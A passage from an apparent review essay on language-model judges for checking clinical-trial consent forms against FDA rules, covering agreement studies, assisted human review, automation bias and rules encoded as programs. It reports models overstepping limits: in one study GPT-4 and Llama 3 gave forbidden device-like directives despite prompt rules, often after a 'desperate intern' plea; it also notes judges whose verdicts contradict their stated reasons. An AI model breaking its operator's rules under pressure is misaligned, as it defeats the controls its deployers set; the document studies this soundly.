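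The task is also narrower than most regulatory checks. A physician has already decided what the summary must contain, so the jury only has to look for it. Rule 1h in InformGen's table, on the expected duration of participation, calls for a similar check. Rule 2a, on describing the reasonably foreseeable risks, requires the judge to work out which risks a careful writer would have foreseen. A result for hospital summaries therefore carries over much more easily to consent-form rules like 1h than to those like 2a.

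### Agreement on a legal question

Supporters need evidence that models can also apply broader rules, and some comes from research on AI regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' compliance before selling them. By some estimates, this takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500 per system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make such assessments from technical documentation. The documents aren't medical, but the judge reads a text written by a model and decides whether it satisfies a legal provision, much as it would with a consent form.

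Real documentation is mostly confidential, so the team had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini write fictional documentation. The model invented AI systems for eight purposes, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. It then wrote documentation excerpts for each system, with each excerpt covering one of five articles of the Act. These articles deal with risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The team steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards particular breaches. Short prompts had at first produced breaches that were too obvious, so the team revised the prompts with help from some of the legal annotators.

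The annotators were six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers who listed regulation among their specialisms. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models received the same excerpts and articles and almost the same instructions, and the team compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings.

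| Judge | Weighted kappa | Average distance from the human median |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.46 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.45 points |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.48 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.56 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.60 points |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.78 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, was within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, or 94% of them. One point is a wide margin on a five-point scale. Even a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of 61% of the individual ratings, since 219 of the 360 were 3 or higher. The medians may be distributed a little differently, but Gemini's result is clearly far better than that baseline.

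A one-point difference can still matter, because a rating of 2 suggests that the system probably doesn't comply, while a 3 leaves the question open. Some of these near agreements would therefore lead to different verdicts. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, also tended to give higher ratings than the lawyers did.

GPT-4o's place in the table is useful for judging InformGen because Wang and colleagues used the same model family. It did respectably on a legal task but wasn't among the best. GPT-5, released a year later, was closer to the lawyers on both measures. Supporters can reasonably argue that results from GPT-4o understate what a newer judge would do, although o3 mini was also newer than GPT-4o and did worse.

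Gemini's agreement with the lawyers (0.863) isn't comparable with their agreement with each other (0.651), so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini agrees with them better than they agree among themselves. Gemini was compared with the median of three annotators, which smooths out the quirks of any one of them. The annotators' agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the individuals directly. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it can handle several raters. A fair test would leave out each annotator in turn and compare that person and the model with the remaining annotators, as *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* did with physicians.

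The models were also at a disadvantage because they had only the documents the team supplied, while annotators could consult websites and legal literature. Marino and colleagues still present their benchmark as a way to track progress, not as proof that models are ready for legal practice. Real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the benchmark requires a single answer about a short excerpt.

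### Why narrow questions help

Agreement was also very high in a medical study that used very specific checks. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, a test in which language models help a physician by searching a patient's records and interviewing a simulated patient. Each answer has its own list of requirements, such as reporting a particular value correctly. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the answer, the requirements and the correct information from the records, and decides whether the answer meets each requirement.

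Eight trained annotators repeated the checks on answers by GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, in English and Chinese. They agreed with the judge on 3,685 of 3,864 items, or 95.4%.

| What the item tests | Items | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 1,848 | 71 | 96.2% |
| Clinical interpretation | 1,434 | 75 | 94.8% |
| Use of earlier parts of the conversation | 248 | 19 | 92.3% |
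| Invented facts and safety | 334 | 14 | 95.8% |

The observed agreement is higher than lopsided labels alone would produce. GLM-5's average score was about 70%, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed with the annotators on about 70% of items. If the judge and the annotators both passed about 70% of items, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be about 0.89, which is very high.

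The annotators were researchers in clinical AI and language processing, not physicians. They had also checked and corrected the requirements, so they knew what each one was supposed to mean. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a clear requirement as its writers intended, but it doesn't show whether a physician would have reached the same verdicts. Du and colleagues also caution that they tested the judge on only one model's answers.

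Results from other medical studies vary much more. Li and colleagues report a median agreement rate of 0.83, based on 13 rates that range from 0.66 to 0.96. The lowest came from a task in which the judge decided whether a medical term matched a database entry exactly, broadly, narrowly or not at all. The highest came from four models that together scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

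Much of the variation in agreement follows the kind of question, as supporters of the judge would expect. Agreement was 0.89 in a study that broke accounts of hospital stays into 13,290 statements and checked each one. It was 0.73 in a study of mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective. A jury of three models, using a rubric that defined each score, reached 0.90 on whether answers about lung cancer care were adequate and safe. Li and colleagues conclude that judges generally do better on well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended ones. The studies also differ in their judges and experts, though, so the type of question may not be the only cause.

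Agreement also depends on how researchers count it. In one of the 13 studies, the judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority of experts in only 51%. The first figure better supports replacing annotators, but the second is more relevant to a regulatory check, because matching any one expert, even a dissenting one, is much easier than finding the answer most experts would give.

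For consent forms, this suggests replacing annotators one rule at a time. A sponsor could let the judge check the rules on duration or the number of participants well before those on risks. It could also split a broad rule into several narrow ones. For instance, a physician could list the serious risks in the protocol, and the judge could check whether the draft mentions each one. Most of the physician's work would then go into preparing the list, which can be reused for every draft of that trial's form.

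### A formal test for replacement

The agreement rate a judge needs before it can replace a human annotator depends on how often people agree with each other on the task. A rate of 85% is high if people agree on 80% of checks but low if they agree on 98%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore proposes a statistical procedure that uses a modest set of human annotations to decide whether replacement is justified. In tests with six models on ten datasets of language and image tasks, models could replace people in some cases, but the results varied with the model and the prompt.

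That procedure requires the same people to annotate every item, which is hard to arrange in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the annotated items, with the possibility of drawing the same item more than once.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human annotations. These form the all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the human annotations with the model's. This gives a mixed panel.
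4. Measure how well the members of each panel agree, and repeat the process many times.

The test supports replacement if agreement in the mixed panel isn't meaningfully lower than in the all-human one. The reasoning is that a model will lower agreement if it judges by a different standard from the human annotators. The test often needs only about 100 items. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

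A pass rate of one half suggests that models can sometimes replace human annotators, but that this can't be assumed. The medical results above therefore don't establish that models can replace annotators in reviewing consent forms. A jury that can replace a physician in finding key facts in a hospital summary may fail on FDA's rules, so it would have to be tested on those rules.

Such a test would be affordable. InformGen's comparison already covers 100 trials, or up to 1,800 checks for one version of the generator, which is enough to test even some rules separately. The main additional cost would be paying at least two qualified people to make each check independently, so that their agreement with each other can be measured. A pass would justify replacing one annotator with the model. Replacing all of them is a bigger step, because the test measures the model by its agreement with the remaining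 annotators.

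## The case for using the judge only to help a human reviewer

In a more cautious approach, the judge finds the relevant passages and marks likely violations, and a qualified reviewer decides whether the text meets each rule.

People who favour this arrangement point out that a false flag takes a reviewer a minute or two to check, while a false pass may let people join a trial without knowing about a serious risk. If a sponsor considers one false pass as bad as 50 false flags, the judge should flag any requirement that has more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being violated. A judge that strict would reject many good drafts if its decisions were final, but the strictness is tolerable when a flag only sends the draft to a reviewer.

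Someone also has to answer for the decision. The institutional review board that approves a consent form remains responsible for that approval, whatever software it uses.

Using the judge to help a human reviewer saves time if checking an answer is quicker than finding one. A consent form is typically at least 15 pages long, and the reviewer doesn't have to search it for the relevant passage if the judge cites it.

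### A randomised test on court files

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this division of work on legal documents. When people sued over a debt don't respond, a California court can rule for the company that bought the debt, but only if its filings meet a list of requirements. A case file has about 55 pages on average. The team's assistant takes each requirement in turn:

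1. It retrieves the pages most likely to matter.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program looks for each of them in the original files and discards any that it can't find.
4. GPT-4.1 returns "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining quotes and tables.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students without it would have had to search many pages. For example, accuracy in judging whether the evidence supported the claimed balance rose from 86% to 95%.

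Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. There is less evidence on catching defects because the cases contained few of them. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of the 18 cases that asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for students without it. Students with the assistant did worse on the debtor's address, by one case out of 19.

The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes and were more accurate than it was on six of the seven requirements, though the differences in accuracy may be due to chance. They also accepted some of its mistakes on cases that unassisted students had decided correctly.

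Unaided human review is a weak alternative at this court. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case, and the court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment. But the students in the experiment were new to the work and used the assistant for a single session, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers become less careful over months.

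### Reviewing consent forms for data reuse

Before a drug company reuses trial data in later research, its staff have to find out what participants agreed to. Amugongo and colleagues built a tool for this at Boehringer Ingelheim. It uses GPT-4.1 to answer 21 questions about each consent form, such as whether independent researchers may receive the data. For most questions the answer is yes, no or "N/A" if the form doesn't cover the point. A human reviewer sees each answer next to the form, with a supporting extract and the model's reasoning, and can correct the answer.

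The team compared the answers with its own experts' answers, first on 438 forms and then on another 488, and revised the prompts three times during the comparison.

| Forms | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 438 | original | 81.6% |
| 89 | original | 84.0% |
| 14 | after first revision | 82.3% |
| 281 | after second revision | 90.7% |
| 104 | after third revision | 92.1% |

These averages hide one very poor result. Experts found that 108 of the 488 forms placed some other restriction on reusing the data, and GPT-4.1 identified only 10 of them. It also reported such restrictions in 43 forms that had none. Its accuracy on this question was 71%, whereas answering "no" every time would have scored 78%.

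This error is especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because an answer of "no restriction" may come with no passage to check. The tool's most common error was easier to spot. In nearly half of its wrong answers, GPT-4.1 answered yes or no on a point that the form didn't address. It always cited real text, so a reviewer could open the passage and see that it didn't support the answer. *For the record*, a review of research on machine-drafted clinical notes, describes a similar contrast. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but omissions may be particularly hard to notice because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

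Amugongo and colleagues report that the tool processes a form in 1.95 minutes, compared with 7.06 minutes for manual review. The tool's time doesn't include the reviewer's, so the real saving is smaller. The experts could also see the model's answers when they set the reference labels for the 488 forms, which may have biased some labels towards those answers. The team didn't test whether reviewers catch the tool's errors, so the study doesn't show how well the tool and a reviewer perform together.

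### Choosing what the reviewer sees

A judge can save more time if the reviewer sees only what it flags. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes such a system at Capital One, an American bank. It has 460 rules for marketing emails. A small model first picks the 50 rules that seem most relevant to an email, and a language model then checks the email against each one and explains its verdict. The first step avoids 89% of the checks and keeps 89% of the relevant rules.

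The best model tested was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. On artificial emails, half of which contained a violation, it caught 74% of violations and had an accuracy of 67%. If the two steps make their errors independently, the workflow catches about 66% of violations (0.89 × 0.74), and a reviewer who reads only the flags never sees the rest.

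The published figures also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 41% of compliant checks. The average email had about ten relevant rules, so a fully compliant one would get about four false flags. Purpura and colleagues intend the system for use under human supervision, but a reviewer would soon tire of that many false alarms, particularly where violations are rare, because an even smaller share of flags would then be real.

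The team scored unreadable model answers as "no violation". Worledge and colleagues made the opposite choice with uncertain cases, counting a human label of "Unclear" as "Not Satisfied" because their assistant should flag anything that needs a closer look. Their default is safer for a tool that supports a reviewer.

Another way to choose which answers a person reviews is to look for disagreement between judges. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a system that monitors a chatbot's answers against criteria drawn from sources such as EU law and French security guidance. The system splits each criterion into four yes-or-no questions. For example, one question on transparency asks whether the answer acknowledges its limitations where they matter to the user's decision. If several judges' scores for an answer differ by more than a set amount, the system refers that answer to a person.

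Dussert tested four small models on 49 hand-labelled cases, with the questions in three different orders. Average agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, while random guessing would give about 50%. Changing only the question order lowered one model's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. With about ten cases per criterion, these figures are rough, but they're too low for any of the four models to be used without close supervision.

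The small models tended to answer "compliant" by default, sometimes even when their written reason described a violation. A program can detect that contradiction and alert a reviewer. Flagging cases where judges disagree is less useful when the judges share this tendency, because a violation they all pass won't be flagged for review.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary clinic to show how a judge could miss a dangerous omission. One model plays an anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks before surgery. Others play specialists and write their own summaries, and a judge compares them with the anaesthetist's. If the anaesthetist's summary omits a critical risk that a specialist's includes, the judge caps the score and refers the case to a person. But suppose the patient once had bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make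 high oxygen levels dangerous even years later. If both summaries omit it, they agree, and the score can be high.

Clegg and colleagues argue that when a language model takes over a safety-critical task, the "burden of proof" moves to the points where a person or a machine evaluates its output. This is a reason to distrust a judge that can't show how it reached a score, but a sponsor that has a person do the final check also needs evidence that this person catches dangerous errors. People could take a long time to confirm the clinic's assessments, even with word-for-word extracts from the patient's record, because the records were complex.

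### Eighteen checks on one form

A judge that is right on most checks can still wrongly flag most compliant forms, because each form goes through many checks. If the judge passes 90% of compliant checks and its errors are independent, a fully compliant form has a 15% chance (0.90^18) of getting through InformGen's 18 rules without a false flag.

| Compliant pass rate | Compliant forms with no false flag | False flags per 100 compliant forms |
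|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5% | 270 |
| 0.90 | 15% | 180 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 90 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 18 |

The reviewer's workload depends on what happens after a flag. If one flag sends the whole form back for a full manual review, a judge with a rate of 0.90 hardly helps, since a person still has to review 85 of every 100 compliant forms. If the reviewer looks only at the flagged rules, those 100 forms require 180 checks instead of 1,800. At a minute each, that's 3 hours instead of 30, and a rate of 0.99 would cut it to 18 minutes.

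The saving is so large because nobody reviews the checks that the judge passed, including any false passes. A reviewer who confirms every verdict, as the law students did, might catch these errors but saves much less time.

Errors probably aren't independent. Amugongo and colleagues found that all 21 answers were right for 186 of the 488 forms, or 38%. Given the accuracy on each question, that would have been true of only about 9% of forms if errors were independent. The errors were concentrated in certain groups of forms. For instance, all 10 Norwegian forms had every answer right, compared with only 6 of the 51 from South Korea. If false flags cluster in the same way, more compliant forms will have no flags than the table suggests, and the others will have more flags each, but the total number of flags will be the same.

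### When reviewers trust the tool too much

The main objection to this view is that reviewers may come to accept whatever the tool passes, making the human decision a formality. This would be automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 cases in which 12 suggestions were wrong, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary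 practice.

Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was error-free.

People also seem to rely too much on AI suggestions when checking documents against written rules. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw suggestions, so the 31% figure may partly reflect how hard those cases were. But the study also varied the effort required, and participants rejected fewer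 suggestions when they had to supply the correct value. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work, and the bias was much weaker in similar studies that did find it. Consent-form reviewers are closer to those experts than to online workers paid by the task. The law students' results are also encouraging, because they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice.

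Supporters of human review therefore want the review process designed to counter automation bias. One safeguard is to have a reviewer who doesn't know the judge's verdicts audit a random sample of the checks it passed. In the data-reuse study, GPT-4.1 reported no further restriction in 435 forms and was wrong about 98 of them. A random sample of 20 of those forms would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one error. If only 2% of passed checks were false passes, the sample would need to be about 150 to have a 95% chance of including one. An audit can show that a rule needs closer review, but it doesn't find the false passes outside the sample.

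Another safeguard is to hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided, though the verdict can still mislead a reviewer who is allowed to change the answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing advice from an AI. In 560 assessments, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. A sponsor could instead keep the reviewer's first answer on record and ask a second person to settle any disagreement with the judge. But a reviewer who decides every rule unaided saves no time, so this makes most sense for rules where a mistake would be serious.

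A compromise is to show the reviewer the relevant passages without the judge's verdict. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

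## The case that agreement with annotators does not establish compliance

People test the judge against human answers whether they want it to replace annotators or assist a reviewer. Sceptics argue that even if a judge matched the annotators on every check, a sponsor couldn't conclude that the consent form complies with the law. The judge might also overlook the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the form, or reach its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the rule.

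### What the text of a form can't settle

Judges and annotators both assess textual compliance, meaning whether a passage contains what a rule requires. Legal compliance also depends on facts outside the text, starting with the review board's approval. The board must review recruitment material and anything else participants receive during the consent process, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Informed Consent*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. Hall Render's *FDA Finalizes Its Informed Consent Guidance for IRBs, Clinical Investigators and Sponsors* (2023) adds that the board should examine the plan for managing the trial's data. A judge can confirm that a form promises confidentiality, but determining whether the promise is realistic requires reading that plan.

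Consent is also a process. FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, the 2014 draft of the current guidance, calls it a mistake to equate informed consent with a signature on a form. A perfect form doesn't show that anyone explained the trial or answered the participant's questions.

The rule set may also be incomplete. FDA's *Guidance for IRBs, clinical investigators, and sponsors* (2023), the official abstract of the consent guidance, explains that FDA's regulations leave in place any federal, state or local law that requires a form to disclose more. Trials supported by the Department of Health and Human Services may also fall under its consent rules, and where those differ from FDA's, the more protective rules apply. InformGen's 18 rules come only from FDA's guidance, so a draft could meet all of them and still break a state law.

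### The same words with a different legal status

*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) shows how much a text's legal status can depend on its purpose. The researchers had GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 act as a decision support tool in a doctor's office. FDA regulates some software of this kind as a medical device. In the prompt, they told the models that the tool was not authorised as a device and so must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They wrote five scenarios and ran each one five times per model. Each began with a question about preventive care and moved on to an emergency, such as sepsis or an opioid overdose.

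| Request | GPT-4: device-like responses | Llama 3: device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Follow-up plea from a "desperate intern" | 20 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

All of the advice was clinically appropriate, so the responses the team counted as non-compliant would have passed a check of medical quality. Some of the advice, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is also what a bystander with no medical training should do.

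These responses broke the rules in the prompt, but they didn't by themselves make either model a medical device. Under the statute, that depends on the software's intended use. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, such models would probably meet the criteria for regulation if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. The 2024 preprint has "non-compliance" in its title, while the journal version, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), has "device-like". The second wording is more accurate because a reader can tell from a response whether it resembles a device's output, but not how the company markets the product.

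FDA has since changed its approach. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave the user a single selected answer instead of a list of options, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) drops that wording. A specific directive still takes software outside the exemption, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy wouldn't cover the emergencies in Weissman's study. Software for urgent decisions remains a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. For less urgent advice, though, labels based on the 2022 guidance may now be out of date, so a judge could agree with all of them and still be wrong about what FDA currently enforces.

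The 2026 guidance also contains pairs of products that FDA treats differently even though they could produce identical text. FDA would not regulate software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, FDA regulates it as a device. Neither a judge nor an annotator could tell from the text alone which version produced it.

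This guidance covers software for clinical decisions, so it doesn't govern consent forms or the tools that check them. But consent forms raise a similar problem. Whether rule 6a (on the number of participants) applies depends on the review board, not on the draft.

Supporters of the judge can reply that the text is the part a drafter controls. A review board can hardly approve a form that omits a required element, however well the investigators explain the trial in person. A lawyer who read only the form couldn't certify legal compliance either, so the objection applies to human readers as well as models. It is an objection to what people conclude from a compliance score.

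How much they can conclude depends on whether the rule is a legal requirement or one of FDA's recommendations.

| Source of the rule | If "met" is correct | If "not met" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation ("must") | The text contains one of the things the law requires | The form probably needs correcting before approval |
| Recommendation ("should") | The text follows FDA's advice | The text departs from FDA's advice, which may be lawful |

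One correct "not met" verdict on a binding requirement is therefore strong evidence of a legal problem, but 18 correct "met" verdicts are only weak evidence that there is none. InformGen's score would be easier to interpret if the paper reported results for binding requirements separately from those for advice.

### Could the judge have written the form itself?

Another objection is that using one model to check another is circular. Kocaman (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, points out that someone has to test the judge's own knowledge of the field, and that if the judge knows enough, it would be better used for the original task. Kocaman, who works for John Snow Labs, a company that trains medical models, proposes blind review by doctors instead. The paper uses this method to compare the company's models with GPT-4o, but the circularity argument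 doesn't depend on the results.

Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, that a model capable of producing a flawed recommendation may also endorse one. In InformGen, GPT-4o wrote many of the drafts and judged all of them. If it lacked the information that a type of drug can damage the heart, it could omit that risk from a draft and then fail to flag the omission when judging it.

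The best reply is that checking a draft for a stated item can be much easier than writing the draft. To write the section on duration, a generator has to find the relevant details in a long protocol, put them into plain language and satisfy several rules at once, whereas the judge only has to check a short passage against one rule. InformGen's results support this. GPT-4o as the judge found violations in about a quarter of the checks on risks in the baseline drafts, including drafts it had written itself. It could find them because it was given FDA's rule, which the baseline generator lacked.

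Genovese and colleagues describe similar evidence from VeriFact, the system behind the 13,290 checked statements in Li and colleagues' review. VeriFact retrieves facts from a patient's record and uses a model to judge whether they support each statement. Its agreement with clinicians improved as it retrieved more facts, which suggests that the model relied on those facts and not only on medical knowledge from its training.

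The reply is weaker when the judge has to notice an omission that the rule doesn't name, because the judge then has to know what the text should have included. In another study in the same review, five openly available models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They matched the clinicians' labels 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% of the time on whether it left out important content.

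Circularity hardly matters for InformGen's rule 1h, which names the item to look for (the expected duration), but it matters a great deal for rule 2a, on reasonably foreseeable risks. Comparing the judge with annotators helps only if the annotators know about risks that the model misses, and Kocaman accepts that human review is only as good as the reviewers' expertise.

### Right verdicts with weak reasons

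Agreement figures measure whether the judge and the annotator gave the same verdict, but they may have done so for different reasons. Suppose a judge passes a paragraph on duration because it has the right heading and sounds thorough. If the paragraph also states the duration, the verdict counts as correct, but the judge may pass the next draft even if the duration is missing.

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from advertising law, not medicine. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, gave language models 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands. The models had to decide whether each post was an advertisement and justify the answer under the Dutch advertising codes. The team removed labels such as "#ad" and varied how much law the prompt contained,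 from only the names of the codes to their full text with explanatory notes.

Two research assistants with legal knowledge then looked for seven types of error in explanations by gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, two small models from 2025. They made 420 assessments across 60 posts. The last two columns show averages for the two models.

| Error in the explanation | All prompts | Names of the codes only | Full text with notes |
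|---|---|---|---|
| Cites no legal provision | 28.6% | 80.0% | 2.1% |
| Citation is unclear | 20.7% | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| Misinterprets the provision | 8.6% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistakes an ordinary feature of the post for a sign of advertising, or the reverse | 7.4% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Invents a legal citation | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Invents content of the post | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Reasoning contradicts the verdict | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

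Giving the models the text of the law greatly improved their explanations but not their verdicts. Both models had an F1 of 0.92 when given only the names of the codes; with the full text and notes, Gemini scored 0.92 and GPT scored 0.90. If the models had been applying the codes, having the text should have made more difference to their verdicts. Gui and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on signs such as promotional language. A simple statistical model that used only words and pairs of words, with no legal text, scored 0.88.

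A senior legal scholar on the team also read four of the explanations and compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". The explanations cited the article that defines advertising but didn't work through its conditions.

The error rates are rough estimates. On the ten posts that both assistants assessed, their agreement was 89%, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.37. The sample also contained many posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so typical posts might produce fewer errors. The models also did more than match words, since their F1 fell by more than 10 points on 95 ambiguous posts, compared with more than 30 for the simple statistical model.

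Asking the judge for a better explanation may not solve the problem. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a theoretical article on liability for medical AI, Xu (2026) argues that a rationale a model writes after the fact is more output, not a record of how it reached its answer. A real citation can also fail to support the claim.

For many checks, however, a reviewer doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. If the judge marks rule 1h as met and quotes "You will take the study drug for about six months", anyone can see that the sentence gives a duration. FDA's decision support guidance similarly recommends giving clinicians the inputs, the sources and an account of how the patient's details match them, so that they can review a recommendation for themselves. Quoting the form works poorly for foreseeable risks, because a quotation can show that the form mentions nausea but not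 that nausea is the only risk worth mentioning.

### Rules as code

Sceptics would prefer a system whose verdict follows from its stated reasons. One way to build it is to turn each rule into a small program. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) does this for photographs and advertisements. A language model splits a rule into parts joined by "and", "or" and "not". A second step scores and criticises the split, and the model revises it until each part is a simple yes-or-no question about the image. Other models answer the questions, and the program combines the answers into a verdict.

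The system averaged an F1 of 79 out of 100 across rules on food safety, construction, social media content and advertising. The same vision model scored 52 when it was just given the rules as text. On the social media rules, the share of false violations fell from 12.1% to 2.0%.

Coded rules are also easy to update. Before 2022, the UK's advertising code prohibited gambling adverts that appealed more to children than to adults. The revised code prohibits any that appeal strongly to children, regardless of their appeal to adults, with an exception for advertisers who take steps to limit the risk. Kim and colleagues recompiled the rule, and their verdict on a casino advert with a cartoon mascot changed from compliant to non-compliant, matching the change in the regulator's rulings. They only had to give the program a new condition, whereas an annotator would have had to redo the old labels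 by hand.

Another option is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the labelled links between them. Chattoraj and Joshi (2026), in *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance*, built one from the federal rules on about 1,700 types of medical device. It links each type to its risk class and required submission. A small language model, Mistral 7B, translates a plain-language description into a database query. They tested the system on 120 device descriptions that an expert had classified.

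| Method | Correct risk class |
|---|---|
| Language model with knowledge graph | 89.1% |
| Language model alone | 79.5% |
| Hard-coded keyword rules | 72.4% |

The result supports combining a model with explicit rules, but not replacing the model with code, since the hard-coded rules did worst. The combined system's lead may be somewhat inflated. Eighty of the descriptions came from FDA's product classification database, and the team filled the graph from FDA's classification databases, so the graph may already have contained many of the answers. Some errors arose because a description didn't mention the device's intended use, and code can't supply that missing information.

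### Coding a rule on duration

Rule 1h suits this approach well. It asks for the expected duration of active participation and, if appropriate, of long-term follow-up. A programmer could code it like this:

1. Record from the protocol whether the trial has a follow-up period.
2. Have a language model extract every length of time from the draft, with the sentence it comes from and whether it refers to treatment or follow-up.
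3. Answer three questions. Does the draft say how long active participation lasts (A)? Does the trial have a follow-up period (B)? Does the draft say how long follow-up lasts (C)?
4. Return "met" if A is true and either B is false or C is true. Otherwise, return "not met" and name the missing item.

The invented paragraph on duration from earlier, with six months of treatment and two years of yearly health checks, gives these results:

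| Draft and trial | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraph, trial with follow-up | yes | yes | yes | met |
| Paragraph without the sentence on follow-up, same trial | yes | yes | no | not met |
| Paragraph without that sentence, trial with no follow-up | yes | no | no | met |

The last two rows have the same text but different verdicts, and InformGen's judge can't distinguish them without the protocol. The program could also check the extracted durations against those in the protocol.

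Some interpretation remains. Step 1 treats "if appropriate" as "if the trial has follow-up", which is a person's reading of FDA's phrase. In some cancer trials, treatment continues until the disease gets worse, so the programmer has to decide whether "until your cancer grows" counts as a duration. The advantage of code is that people make these choices once, openly, and the program applies them to every form. It also applies them literally. The program in the study of share narratives, for example, counted a stock phrase as a violation where a person might have accepted it. Step 2 still relies on a language model, which can misread the draft.

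### Why "reasonably foreseeable risks" resists coding

A program for rule 2a would need to determine, for every possible harm, whether it is a reasonably foreseeable risk of this trial. The regulation does not list which harms qualify. The answer depends on earlier trials, animal studies, similar drugs and the participants' health, and it can change when new results arrive.

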